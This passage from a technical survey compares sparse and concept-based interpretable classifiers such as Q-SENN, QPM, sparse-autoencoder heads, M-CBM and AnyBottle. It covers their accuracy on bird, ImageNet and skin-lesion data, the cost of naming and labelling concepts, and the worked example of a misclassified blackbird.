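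Norrenbrock and colleagues call Q-SENN exceptionally robust to misleading backgrounds, based on TravelingBirds, where each species' usual background changes between training and testing. With ResNet-50, Q-SENN reached 67.3% accuracy, against 39.4% for the dense network. Its advantage depends heavily on the backbone. With Inception-v3, which Koh and colleagues used, Q-SENN reached 50.5%, the dense network 47.9% and a concept bottleneck 51.8%. With ResNet-50, Q-SENN scored higher without quantization, at 70.0%.

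### Choosing features and classes in one optimization

Q-SENN fixes only the average number of features per class, so some classes use many more than others, and every class keeps a bias term. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) gives every class exactly five features, all with a weight of 1 and no bias term, so a class score is the sum of five feature values.

QPM chooses the pool and the five features of each class together, as a problem in yes-or-no variables. Let s_d be 1 if feature d is in the pool, and w_cd be 1 if class c uses feature d. The problem is to maximise

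Σ_c Σ_d a_cd w_cd s_d − Σ_d Σ_e r_de s_d s_e + Σ_d b_d s_d

under three constraints:

Σ_d s_d = 50

Σ_d w_cd s_d = 5 for every class c

Σ_d w_cd w_kd s_d ≤ 4 for every two different classes c and k

The number a_cd is the correlation, over the training pictures, between feature d and membership of class c, so the first sum favours assigning each class the features that predict it. The second sum penalises a pool that contains near-duplicates, where r_de measures how alike features d and e are in the classes they predict. The last sum favours features that respond to a small area of the picture. The third constraint prevents two classes from having the same five features, which would give them identical scores on every picture.

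In a small example with invented correlations, the program must select three of four features and assign two of them to each class. The example omits the similarity and area terms.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Class B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Features 1 and 2 are the best pair for both classes, but the classes cannot use the same pair. Giving class A features 1 and 3 and class B features 1 and 2 yields a total of 1.0 + 1.1 = 2.1. Giving class A features 1 and 2 and class B features 1 and 4 yields 2.0. The program therefore selects features 1, 2 and 3, and class A uses feature 3 where class B uses feature 2.

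The full problem is too large to solve exactly, so the researchers begin with looser constraints and add the strict ones only for classes that violate them. This takes about three and a half hours for the birds and 11 hours for ImageNet. They describe the result as optimal, but it is optimal only for the simplified problem. A three-day run on the original problem for the birds found solutions 0.5% better by the formula, but the resulting networks were no more accurate. After the optimization, QPM fine-tunes the backbone with the assignment fixed, as in the SLDD-Model.

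### Accuracy with five features

Norrenbrock and colleagues compared all three systems with the same backbone, ResNet-50.

| Method | Birds | ImageNet | Total features, birds / ImageNet | Features per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 86.6% | 76.1% | 2,048 / 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Sparse head, no fine-tuning | 78.0% | 58.0% | 809 / 1,627 | 5 |
| SLDD-Model | 84.5% | 72.7% | 50 / 50 | 5 |
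| Q-SENN | 84.7% | 74.3% | 50 / 50 | 5 |
| QPM | 85.1% | 74.2% | 50 / 50 | 5 |

QPM is 1.5 points below the dense network on the birds and 1.9 points below on ImageNet. It is slightly ahead of Q-SENN on the birds but not on ImageNet, so the main reason to prefer QPM is that its classes are easier to compare.

For this comparison, the researchers cropped each photograph to the bird using hand-drawn outlines. Without cropping, Q-SENN still reached 85.9% on larger photographs, compared with 86.7% for the dense network. QPM gave similar results with several other backbones, and *DINO-QPM* (2026) adapts it to visual foundation models, which are large networks pretrained for general use.

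### When two classes share four features

Because QPM's weights are equal, we can state exactly how the model separates two similar classes. In the ImageNet model, Rottweiler and Doberman share four features, and each has a fifth that responds to its own type of head. Suppose the four shared features add up to 6.0 on a photograph, the Rottweiler head feature is 1.4 and the Doberman head feature is 0.3. Rottweiler then scores 7.4 and Doberman 6.3. The shared features add the same amount to both scores, whatever their values, so the difference of 1.1 comes only from the head features.

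The SLDD-Model can't be read this way because a feature shared by two breeds can have different weights, such as 0.9 for one and 0.4 for the other. The shared feature then also affects the choice between the breeds, so the reader has to consider all the features.

The contrast also predicts mistakes. QPM classified a Doberman with its head out of view as a Rottweiler. It distinguishes the bronzed cowbird from the shiny cowbird by the bronzed cowbird's red eye, as people do, and can confuse the two when the red eye isn't visible. These are examples the researchers selected, so they illustrate the explanation but don't show how often it predicts an error.

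Such clear contrasts are also uncommon. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *CHiQPM*, report that only 0.13% of pairs of bird classes in QPM, or about 26 of 19,900, share all but one feature. CHiQPM adds a constraint that forces the most similar classes to share four of their five features. If those classes don't have four properties in common, the constraint can make the shared features less reliable, so the number of forced pairs needs tuning.

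CHiQPM can also return a set of classes when the distinguishing feature is unclear. For example, if it barely detects a bronzed cowbird's pale eye, it returns several black bird species that share the features it did find. It uses separate labelled pictures to calculate how large these sets must be to contain the right class at a chosen average rate. That rate is guaranteed only if new pictures come from the same source as the labelled ones.

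### What the bird labels reveal about the features

Researchers chose the names "red eye" and "head" after training, by looking at where the features respond. To test such names, the SLDD-Model's developers used the bird attributes, which were not used in training. For each feature and attribute, they took the feature's average value on photographs with the attribute and subtracted its average on photographs without it. Some features matched a colour, one matched a needle-shaped bill, and others matched none of the attributes.

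The Q-SENN paper summarizes this in one score per model. It divides each feature's largest difference for any attribute by the feature's average value, then averages over the features. The score was 1.0 for a dense network, 1.9 for the SLDD-Model, 2.2 for Q-SENN and 3.0 for a concept bottleneck trained on some of the same attributes. Q-SENN without quantization scored 3.1, so the equal weights that simplify the head seem to make its features match human attributes less well.

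They also tried to name features without labels by using CLIP to score every training photograph against phrases such as "a red wing of a bird". Each feature was named after the phrase whose scores best followed its values. On average, CLIP's top-ranked name came only 43rd of 312 when the researchers ranked the attributes with the human labels. Within one group, such as wing colours, its average rank was 2.7. CLIP is therefore more useful for choosing among wing colours than for identifying that a feature concerns the wing.

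The QPM paper checks the similarities between species instead of individual features. For the 25 pairs of species with the most similar attributes, the similarity in QPM's assignments was 47.9% of the similarity in the human labels, compared with 34.0% for the dense network and 23.4% for Q-SENN. QPM's result is the best of the three, but it means these pairs share only a little over two of their five features on average.

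On photographs of the two cowbirds, the red-eye feature's value was higher when annotators had recorded a red eye, by almost four times its average. Across all species, most of this difference disappeared because the feature also responds to other things. Norrenbrock and colleagues suggest that a feature may have one meaning among similar classes and several meanings overall, but they call their evidence anecdotal. A reader who learns the feature's name from the cowbirds could therefore misread it in the explanation of an unrelated bird.

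#### Naming without an attribute list

Without attributes to check a feature against, a person has to propose a meaning for it and look for photographs that contradict that meaning. The SLDD-Model's developers did this for a feature in an aircraft classifier that seemed to respond to four-engined aircraft. Among pictures of two four-engined types, the feature's activation was lowest where the engines were hard to see, which supports that interpretation. The developers add that the feature might also respond to propellers.

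### A different network from the original

Wong and colleagues left the backbone unchanged, so their sparse head could reveal a fault in a toxicity classifier that people were already using. QPM fine-tunes the network, so its explanation describes the retrained version, whose features may differ from the original's even on pictures where both give the same answer. A hospital therefore cannot rely on QPM's explanation to audit its existing classifier. If the hospital is choosing a new classifier, it can use the retrained network itself, and the explanation then describes the model that makes the decisions, but the hospital still has to test that model's accuracy and errors separately.

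Retraining also takes much longer than the six hours that Wong and colleagues needed to fit their ImageNet heads. On ImageNet, QPM takes about 71 hours after the dense network is finished, including 60 for fine-tuning, and the SLDD-Model and Q-SENN each take about 120 hours. On the bird images, the total ranges from two hours for the SLDD-Model to five for QPM. Retraining does not increase the time the network takes to classify a picture.

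QPM's short explanations also cannot define a class by the absence of a property, because the model has no negative weights. If every species but one had a black beak, the simplest description of the exception would be "no black beak", but QPM would have to assign the black-beak feature to all the others.

The features still have no names. There are only 50 to examine instead of 2,048, and examining them would cost about $18 at the rate Wong and colleagues paid their annotators. But each ImageNet feature is used for about 100 classes, or a tenth of the pictures, and people's understanding of ordinary neurons weakened outside the top 1% of pictures. Retrained features may be easier to understand, but Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge that measuring this requires experiments with people.

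## Heads built on features found by sparse autoencoders

Unlike QPM, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) leaves the backbone unchanged and reconstructs the backbone's feature vector from a few active units. Ideally, each unit responds to one thing, even where the backbone's neurons respond to several. The head then uses these units, or concepts derived from them.

### Three properties in two features

In superposition, patterns share neurons. For example, a backbone with two neurons might learn three properties of birds, each of which activates the neurons in a different proportion.

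| Property in the picture | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red shoulder patch | 2.0 | 0 |
| Yellow head | 0 | 2.0 |
| White wing patch | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Feature 1 responds to red patches and white patches, and feature 2 responds to yellow heads and white patches. Neither feature identifies a white patch on its own, but the two together do, because only a white patch activates both.

This works as long as the properties rarely occur together. A bird with a fainter red patch (1.2) and a fainter yellow head (1.6) would produce the same features as one with a white wing patch, and no later layer could distinguish the two birds.

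### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE looks for such directions without knowing what they are. In the version that De Santis and colleagues use, the encoder turns the features a into unit values h, and the decoder turns these back into an approximation â of the features:

h = ReLU(W_Eᵀ(a − b_D) + b_E)

â = W_Dᵀh + b_D

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices W_E and W_D and the biases b_E and b_D are learned. Each unit has its own row in W_D, its direction, which the decoder multiplies by the unit's value and adds to the result. Training minimises the average over all pictures of

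‖a − â‖² + λ Σⱼ hⱼ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt features, and the second penalises active units. No labels of any kind appear in the formula.

In the example, an SAE with three units and b_D = 0 could compute

h₁ = ReLU(a₁ − 0.75a₂)

h₂ = ReLU(a₂ − (4/3)a₁)

h₃ = ReLU(2.5a₁ + 2.5a₂ − 5)

For the white wing patch, the unit values are 0, 0 and 2. If the third unit's direction is (0.6, 0.8), the decoder returns 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), an exact reconstruction. Only the first unit is active for the red patch, and only the second for the yellow head, so each property now has its own unit.

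The penalty explains why training would produce the third unit. The first two units could rebuild the white patch with values of 1.2 and 1.6, which add up to 2.8. The third unit can rebuild it with a value of only 2.0.

The sparsity penalty favours descriptions that use few features, but it does not guarantee that people can interpret those features. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this in *Discover-then-Name*, although they often found interpretable features in practice.

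For ImageNet, De Santis and colleagues trained an SAE with 8,192 units on the 2,048 features of ResNet-50. An image activated 39 of these units on average. The original head kept about 97% of its accuracy when given the SAE's reconstructed features, so the SAE had lost a little of the information the head uses. Their SAE for birds had only as many units as the backbone has features, and their SAE for skin photographs had a quarter as many. These two SAEs cannot recover more properties than the backbone has features, though they can still find clearer directions.

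SAEs also need supervision. De Santis and colleagues found no settings that worked for every collection, and they inspected the pictures that activated a random sample of units before continuing. Many units never activate.

### The nearest word as a name

Rao and colleagues built DN-CBM on CLIP's image encoder. They trained the sparse autoencoder once, on CC3M, a large collection of web images, and used its units directly as the concept layer.

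CLIP makes the naming easy. If only unit j is active, the decoder returns a vector along that unit's direction pⱼ, and CLIP can compare this vector with text. Rao and colleagues took the 20,000 most frequent English words and gave each unit the word v with the highest

cos(pⱼ, T(v))

where T is CLIP's text encoder. A penalised linear head then combines the named units into class scores. In one of their examples, "colorful", "spheres" and "fence" lead to the answer "ball pit".

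Nobody has to write a concept list or label an image. The method uses the same units for ImageNet, Places365, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) attributes its efficiency to training only the head for each new task.

In a user study, participants looked at the pictures that most activate each unit and judged whether the pictures had something in common and whether the unit's name fitted them. They found the SAE units more coherent than CLIP's own neurons. Units whose directions had a low cosine similarity to every word were less coherent, so a low cosine is a useful warning that a unit may be incoherent. But the procedure names a unit however low its cosine is, and the head can still use that unit.

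In examples published by De Santis and colleagues, DN-CBM's largest contributions for a photograph of a bridegroom came from "bridal" and "couple", followed by a misspelling of "Beijing". It misclassified a great grey shrike based on "colors", "kramer", "field", "beige" and "flea". It correctly classified a melanoma, but from the concepts "magnesium" and "ted". De Santis and colleagues are a rival group and chose these examples, but the examples fit the method's design, since an SAE trained on general web images and a list of common words are both poorly suited to skin lesions.

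DN-CBM's accuracy depends heavily on the number of units behind each decision. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) reports 68.4% accuracy for DN-CBM on the bird dataset, compared with 72.1% for an ordinary linear head on the same CLIP features. De Santis and colleagues got 38.2% with the same type of encoder when they limited the number of contributing concepts (NCC) to 5. The two groups' training may have differed in other ways, but the 30-point gap suggests that much of DN-CBM's accuracy comes from many small contributions.

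Gong and colleagues use the SAE only to propose concepts. A multimodal language model (one that accepts pictures and text) describes the pictures that activate each unit, condenses the descriptions into phrases, and scores each phrase from 1 to 10 on how visible, distinctive and free of shortcuts it is. Their method then approximates CLIP's vector for a picture as a sum of a few phrase vectors, discards the remainder, and trains a linear head on the sum. Accuracy on the birds was 72.0%, almost the same as the ordinary head's.

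That is better than DN-CBM, but the accuracy may be too high to count as evidence that the phrases explain the predictions. With a larger version of CLIP and no trained head, accuracy on ImageNet was 72.89% with the sums of phrase vectors and 72.90% with the original vectors. If the phrase vectors can reconstruct nearly everything CLIP encodes, they also carry information that the phrases do not describe, and the head can use it.

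### Forty-two concepts for each picture

Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, also start from what a network has already learned, but their system, UCBM, does not use an SAE. It finds concepts by non-negative matrix factorisation, through an existing method called CRAFT. With the features of all pictures as the rows of a matrix A, the method looks for matrices U and C that minimise

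‖A − UC‖²

without any negative entries. Each row of C is a concept vector, and U records how much of each concept a picture contains. Schrodi and colleagues point out that an SAE solves the same problem under different constraints. The concept's value for a new picture is the cosine similarity between its features and the concept vector.

These similarities are rarely exactly zero, so almost every concept affects every decision, even when each class has only a few non-zero weights. UCBM therefore adds a gate that subtracts a learned offset from each similarity, keeps the k largest results and sets the others to zero. With values of 0.57, 0.34, 0.20 and 0.05 and k = 2, only the first two reach the head. For another picture, the gate may keep two different concepts.

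The table counts a concept as active if its value is nonzero and it has a nonzero weight for at least one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Model | Active concepts per ImageNet picture | ImageNet accuracy | Bird accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | – | 80.9% | 76.7% |
| Label-free CBM | 4,238 | 78.1% | 74.4% |
| VLG-CBM | 3,019 | 78.8% | 75.4% |
| UCBM without gate | 3,000 | 79.8% | 75.2% |
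| UCBM with gate | 42 | 79.3% | 75.0% |

The gate lowers ImageNet accuracy by half a point and removes almost 99% of the active concepts. It also limits leakage. When Schrodi and colleagues replaced the discovered concepts with random ones, accuracy fell quickly as k decreased, whereas the model kept most of its accuracy with the discovered concepts.

Editing a saw blade out of a photograph lowered the value of the saw-blade concept from about 0.5 to 0.25. In a user study, people strongly preferred UCBM's explanations to Label-free CBM's, which often cited things not in the picture. People's preference for an explanation is weaker evidence than their ability to predict the model's behaviour from it, which Wong and colleagues had tested for sparse heads.

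UCBM's concepts are unnamed sets of image crops. Schrodi and colleagues tried naming them with GPT-4o, but many of the descriptions were poor, especially for abstract concepts and those not about an object, so they corrected names by hand. They also acknowledge that some concepts still mix unrelated things.

### A name as a hypothesis

DN-CBM names each SAE unit and relies on the name being correct. De Santis and colleagues object that the name is only a hypothesis about what the unit responds to, and is often difficult to validate. Their system, M-CBM, therefore uses the SAE to discover concepts, then replaces the SAE's units with newly trained ones. M-CBM works with any backbone and has four steps.

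1. Train an SAE on the backbone's features and remove the units that hardly ever activate.
2. Show GPT-4.1, a multimodal language model, ten pictures that activate a unit most, with the responsible regions highlighted, and ten that do not activate it. Half of the second ten resemble the first ten closely, which helps the model to find the difference. It proposes a short description and may not use class names. Units with nearly identical descriptions become one concept.
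3. Have GPT-4.1 label about 1,000 pictures for each concept as showing it or not. Half of them activate the unit. The model sees 25 pictures at a time, next to 25 reference pictures that activate the unit most.
4. Train a new linear concept layer on the frozen backbone to predict these labels, then fit a sparse head with the GLM-SAGA solver.

Most pictures have labels for only a few concepts, so the loss in the fourth step averages over only the labelled picture-concept pairs.

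A unit named "black mask across eyes" might also respond to dark caps. DN-CBM would then count a dark cap as a mask. In M-CBM, GPT-4.1 can label the capped birds as having no mask, and the new unit trained on those labels learns not to respond to them. This works only if the labelled pictures include capped birds. M-CBM selects the active pictures from the top of the original unit's activation range, usually the strongest 5%, so a picture of a capped bird that activates the unit moderately may not be labelled.

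The replacement also moves the concept away from the backbone's own direction and towards the name. The new bottleneck is therefore easier to read, but it describes the original network less directly.

Concepts found in the backbone can also be new to experts. De Santis and colleagues cite work in which researchers extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

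#### Accuracy with five contributing concepts

The table compares the systems at an NCC of 5. It uses the corrected version of VLG-CBM, in which the detector is given every concept for every picture. DN-CBM uses a CLIP encoder, so the black-box figures are not an upper limit for it.

| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 76.67% | 79.37% | 76.15% |
| M-CBM | 73.70% | 72.75% | 72.18% |
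| VLG-CBM, corrected | 69.12% | 64.55% | – |
| Label-free CBM | 58.08% | 61.44% | 62.20% |
| DN-CBM | 48.12% | 43.92% | 60.23% |

M-CBM scores 3 points below the black box on the birds, 4 on ImageNet and almost 7 on the skin lesions. It correctly classified the shrike that DN-CBM misclassified. "Black mask across eyes" contributed 4.64 to the score, "gray body with white underparts" 1.75 and "white wingbars on gray wings" 1.60. In a skin photograph that M-CBM misclassified, it detected blue-grey nests that were not there, and setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis.

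Its concept layer also reproduces its labels much better, with a ranking score of 0.90 on the birds, compared with 0.62 for the corrected VLG-CBM and 0.5 for guessing. But each system was scored on its own machine-made labels, so these scores measure whether the concepts are learnable and consistent, not whether they are right.

#### What the labels cost and how good they are

Naming a concept costs about $0.02 and its 1,000 labels cost about $0.14, for a total of $0.16 per concept. That comes to about $44 for the 278 bird concepts, $12 for the 73 skin concepts and $424 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts. At two minutes per concept, labelling for ImageNet takes nearly four days. Wong and colleagues paid human annotators about $0.35 per feature for the name alone.

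De Santis and colleagues checked the labelling procedure against human labels for the attributes of the bird photographs. GPT-4.1 agreed with the human labels in 69.5% of cases with the reference pictures and 65.9% without them. Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the human labels, and some comes from showing the pictures in a grid, because agreement rose to 74.0% when GPT-4.1 saw one picture at a time. Showing pictures one at a time would raise the cost of labelling ImageNet from $370 to $9,250.

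A reference grid can mislead the labeller if the SAE unit mixes two concepts. To test this, the researchers replaced 5 of the 25 reference pictures with pictures of another bird attribute. GPT-4.1 wrongly reported the concept in 23.2% of pictures showing that other attribute, compared with 19.8% of ordinary pictures without the concept. The researchers call the difference negligible, and it is not statistically significant. But only 293 pictures showed the other attribute, so the test could easily have missed a real difference of this size.

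The choice of language model matters more. When De Santis and colleagues used the open model InternVL3.5 instead of GPT-4.1, its descriptions were more generic, so more of them merged and the ImageNet vocabulary shrank from 2,648 concepts to 1,768. ImageNet accuracy fell from 72.2% to 56.8%. On the birds it fell by only 2 points, although the ranking score for the concepts dropped from 0.90 to 0.74. De Santis and colleagues suspect that leakage compensated for the worse concepts on the birds, where separating the classes takes less information.

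### Selecting units by what the head still gets wrong

An SAE trained on general pictures has thousands of units, but one task needs only a few. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) selects units with the help of a teacher, an ordinary black-box classifier trained on the same frozen backbone. The student is a linear head on the units selected so far. The image backbone produces a feature vector for each patch of the picture, so each unit has one value per patch, and the largest of these is used as its value for the whole picture.

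AnyBottle adds one unit per round.

1. It fits the selected units to the teacher's outputs by least squares. The difference that remains is the residual R.
2. It takes the pictures with the largest residuals and finds the patches that matter to the teacher but not to the student.
3. It makes a shortlist of the unselected units that are strongly active on those patches in several pictures.
4. It gives each unit on the shortlist the score sⱼ = ‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖, where cⱼ lists the unit's values on all pictures, and adds the unit with the highest score.
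5. It retrains the student and starts the next round.

For example, one class might have residuals of 0.8, 0.6, 0 and 0 on four pictures. A unit with the values 1, 1, 0 and 0 scores 1.4/√2 = 0.99, while a unit with the value 1 on all four pictures scores 1.4/√4 = 0.70. AnyBottle would choose the first, which is active only where the student's residual is above zero. In one run on ten easy ImageNet classes, the eleventh round added a unit for toothed chains, which improved the recognition of chainsaws.

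Selection stops when the student is close enough to the teacher or no longer improves.

#### Heads that work with any number of concepts

The final head is trained with nested dropout. Each training step draws a random number l, keeps the first l units in order of selection and sets the rest to zero, so the head learns to classify both with 3 units and with 30. After training, it can add units one at a time and stop when its confidence is high enough. It needed two units to pass 90% confidence for a gorilla and three for a boxer dog, but 14 to reach 95% for a polar bear.

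The table gives the number of selected units and the gap to the teacher in percentage points, with accuracy averaged over the classes. The last two columns give the results for units picked at random.

| Collection | Units selected | Gap to teacher | Random units | Gap with random units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten easy ImageNet classes | 34 | +0.3 | 185 | +0.2 |
| Ten dog breeds | 37 | −1.8 | 129 | −1.4 |
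| 15 kinds of machine | 110 | +0.3 | 265 | +0.4 |
| 20 animals and machines | 76 | −0.3 | 150 | −0.9 |
| 102 kinds of flower | 166 | +1.1 | 231 | +1.0 |
| Seven kinds of skin lesion | 447 | −2.2 | 428 | −11.7 |

On every collection except the skin lesions, AnyBottle used 16 to 60 times fewer units than a linear probe trained on the SAE's full dictionary of 8,192, counting only the probe's active units. On the skin lesions, AnyBottle needed about half as many units as the probe, and it took 135 units to reach 90% of its own final accuracy. Stammer and colleagues attribute this to a difficult task and a weak teacher.

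On the first five collections, the random units came about as close to the teacher's accuracy as the selected ones, so AnyBottle's selection mainly shortens the list there. Accuracy near the teacher's therefore doesn't show that the chosen units are meaningful. On the skin lesions, selection made a difference of more than 9 points.

Stammer and colleagues name units with an automated agent that generates or edits pictures to test, for example, whether a unit depends on colour or on shape. This is practical for a few dozen units but not for thousands. They have not yet verified the resulting names, and they recommend that a person check them. They also warn that the student copies the teacher, so if the teacher relies on a misleading background, the bottleneck will too.

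Another reason the AnyBottle results need independent repetition is that, as the researchers disclose, they used AI agents to write and run code for AnyBottle and the systems compared with it, and did not systematically verify all of this code.

#### News and medical abstracts

The method also works on text, with a language model as the backbone. On AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, AnyBottle reached 90.4% accuracy with about 94 units, while a probe on the SAE's units needed 31,477 to reach the same accuracy. On sentences from medical abstracts, AnyBottle reached 76.0% with 100 units, and the probe reached 73.6% with 25,893.

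With a poor teacher, AnyBottle was much less accurate than a probe trained on the true labels. When the teacher was a language model with no training on AG News, AnyBottle reached 70.5% accuracy with 30 units, slightly above the teacher's own accuracy. The probe reached 88.3%.

### SAE units compared with raw features

An SAE computes its units from the features, so it cannot add information about the image or text. It could still help a head learn from few examples if one unit already matches the property the head needs.

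In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested heads built on SAE units, using activations from the language model Gemma-2-9B and 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline was on the front page. For each task, they fitted a penalised linear classifier to the 16 or 128 SAE units whose average values differed most between the two answers. They compared this with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including ordinary logistic regression.

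They asked whether a practitioner would gain anything by adding SAE probes to these methods. For each task, the practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data and only then checks its result on test data, so that a lucky test result can't favour the SAE. With plenty of data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have dropped slightly.

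SAE probes gave no average advantage when training examples were scarce or when one answer was rare. When training labels were wrong, they did no better than logistic regression on the raw features. On eight tasks whose test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, they often did worse. SAEs that left more units active at once gave better probes, which suggests that the sparsest descriptions lose information the tasks need.

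Part of the failure on changed texts came from units unrelated to the task. For example, one of the eight units in a probe for the phrase "living room" was for materials used in scientific experiments. Another language model, o1, ranked the units by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, and keeping only the top unit improved the probe on the changed texts. A developer could simplify a head this way, but the gains were small.

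Kantamneni and colleagues also cite a study in which SAE units separated geographical facts less well than ordinary neurons, and another in which SAE units helped find and remove a bias in a classifier.

Their experiments do not settle the question for sparse heads, because the competing methods could use all the raw features. Someone who wants short explanations needs a comparison between a few SAE-based concepts and a few raw features. On ImageNet, with an average of five non-zero weights per class, M-CBM reached 71.2%, while the sparse head that Norrenbrock and colleagues fitted to raw ResNet-50 features reached 58.0%. Both started from networks with about 76% accuracy, so SAE-based concepts do seem to help when explanations have to be short.

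It is unclear how much of those 13 points comes from the SAE. M-CBM trains each concept as a new weighted sum of all 2,048 features, and even concepts with random names carry a lot of class information. A fairer test would fit the same sparse head to raw features, SAE units and M-CBM's retrained concepts, with the same backbone and NCC.

### Repeating the discovery

If an SAE finds the properties that a backbone has learned, a second SAE trained from a different random start should find most of the same ones. The small variations in the accuracies above do not show whether this happens. M-CBM's accuracy on the birds varied by only 0.13 points over three runs, but De Santis and colleagues used the same concept labels in all three. Schrodi and colleagues also kept the discovered concepts fixed when they repeated UCBM's training.

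Stammer and colleagues averaged AnyBottle's results over three runs. The number of selected units averaged 110 for the machines, varying by 14, and 447 for the skin lesions, varying by 30. Runs that selected similar numbers of units may still have selected different ones, since the random selections show that equally accurate heads can use different units.

A developer can test stability by training two SAEs on the same features from different random starts and matching each unit in the first to the unit in the second with the closest direction. In the three-property example, the second SAE should again have a unit close to (0.6, 0.8). A unit without a close match may depend on the random start, and a head that uses it could give a different explanation for the same photograph after retraining, even if its answer stays the same.

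## The methods compared by cost and by what they explain

Researchers have tried most of these systems on the same 200 bird species, so we can roughly compare what they require. The table leaves out what every method needs, namely about 6,000 training photographs with species names and a network already trained on other pictures. Entries marked "est." are estimates or were calculated by multiplying reported numbers.

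| Method | Human labels before training | Machine labels and their price | Computation | Human work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck, labels for each photograph | 3.7 million entries, from about 330,000 questions (est.) | None | A few hours (est.) | Measure concept accuracy on spare labels |
| Concept bottleneck, one list per species | 22,400 entries from a field guide (est.) | None | A few hours (est.) | Measure concept accuracy on spare labels |
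| Post-hoc CBM | 11,200 labels | None | Minutes (est.) | Check 112 concept directions |
| Label-free CBM | None | 1.3 million CLIP scores (est.), no fee per label | Minutes to hours | Check 211 names |
| M-CBM | None | 278 concepts for about $44 (est.) | Three stages of 5 to 20 minutes, plus 9 hours of labelling (est.) | Check 278 names |
| Sparse head, backbone unchanged | None | None | Under an hour (est.) | Name up to 2,048 features for $717, or 809 for $283 (est.) |
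| QPM | None | None | About five hours | Name 50 features for $18 (est.) |

The naming prices are based on the rate Wong and colleagues paid, $0.35 per feature for five annotators. The lower figure for the sparse head is for a version with five features per class, which uses 809 of the 2,048 features on the bird dataset.

To compare the hand-made labels with the rest, we assume a price of one cent per question. The 330,000 questions would then cost $3,300, or $0.28 per photograph. At that price, naming all 2,048 features costs as much as labelling about 2,560 photographs by hand, and M-CBM's machine labels cost as much as labelling 160.

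The $44 does not include human checking. Asking people whether the 278 names fit would cost another $97, at $0.35 per concept. Measuring concept accuracy on 100 photographs per concept would take 27,800 human answers, or $278 at one cent each. A builder who wants the evidence that hand-made labels provide would therefore pay several times the advertised $44, though still much less than $3,300.

Hand-made labels also stay usable when the backbone changes, because they describe the photographs rather than a particular network. Naming all 2,048 features separately for each of five successive backbones would cost about $3,600 in total.

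### How the ranking changes

The next table shows how the costs grow with the number of classes. The sparse heads use five features per class on average, so the 35 features given for skin are the maximum for seven classes.

| | Skin lesions, 7 classes | Birds, 200 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-CBM, machine names and labels | 73 concepts, $12 | 278 concepts, $44 | 2,648 concepts, $424 |
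| Sparse head, naming by people | 35 features, $12 | 809 features, $283 | 1,627 features, $569 |
| QPM, naming by people | – | 50 features, $18 | 50 features, $18 |

M-CBM costs the same as the sparse head on the seven-class dataset, a sixth as much on the bird dataset and about three quarters as much on ImageNet. The sparse head's cost levels off at $717 because the backbone has only 2,048 features, however many classes there are. M-CBM would exceed that amount at about 4,500 concepts.

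QPM's naming cost does not grow at all, but with only 50 features, each name has to fit pictures from more classes.

Labeling each photograph by hand scales worst. Asking 28 questions about each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs would cost about $360,000 at one cent per question. Even then, 28 questions would hardly be enough to separate 1,000 everyday classes.

If only specialists can answer, each answer costs more, so methods that need few answers have an advantage. At one minute per item, a dermatologist would need 54 hours to label SkinCon's 3,230 photographs, 73 minutes to check M-CBM's skin concepts and 35 minutes to name 35 features. Dermatologists can name features using an established vocabulary, which Daneshjou and colleagues say everyday picture collections lack.

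If specialists have already recorded the concepts for another purpose, as radiologists had for the knee X-rays, the labels cost the builder nothing and naming features afterwards becomes the more expensive method.

Later changes to the concept list also cost money. One more bird attribute would take about 11,800 answers, or 200 if all photographs of a species share one answer.

### One misclassified blackbird

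Suppose a photograph shows a male red-winged blackbird whose black feathers cover most of the red shoulder patch, leaving only its yellow border visible, and the classifier labels it "yellow-headed blackbird". The scores below use the invented weights from the first section with new activations.

The concept bottleneck predicts 0.7 for yellow head, 0.1 for white wing patch, 0.3 for red shoulder patch, 0.9 for black body and 0.1 for heavily streaked body. The yellow-headed blackbird scores 1.30 and the red-winged blackbird −0.35. The yellow-headed blackbird wins because of the value for yellow head, which adds 1.40 to its score and subtracts 1.40 from the other. A birdwatcher who sees that the head is black can set this value to 0, which changes the scores to −0.10 and 1.05 and corrects the answer to red-winged blackbird.

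The sparse head gives 1.2 for feature 2 and 0.8 for feature 3. The yellow-headed blackbird scores 0.76 and the red-winged blackbird 0.36. The birdwatcher had noted "yellow head" for feature 2 because its top photographs all show yellow heads. On this photograph, the feature's grid is highest at the shoulder, so her note was too narrow. Setting feature 2 to zero changes the scores to −0.32 for the yellow-headed and 0.72 for the red-winged, which also corrects the answer.

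The table adds other designs. Its entries follow from how each design works, not from an experiment.

| Method | What it reports | What the user can check | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2,048 small contributions | Very little | Single features, with little effect |
| Bottleneck with hand-made labels | "Yellow head" decided the answer | The bird's head, and how often this concept is right | The value for "yellow head" |
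| M-CBM | A machine-written phrase, such as "yellow patch on black plumage" | Whether the phrase fits the photograph | The value, although here it is correct |
| Post-hoc CBM with residual | Named contributions plus an unnamed amount | The named part | The named part only |
| Sparse head | Feature 2 decided the answer | Its top photographs and its location in this one | The feature's value or its weight |
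| QPM | Which of the five features the two species do not share | The same as for the sparse head | The feature's value |

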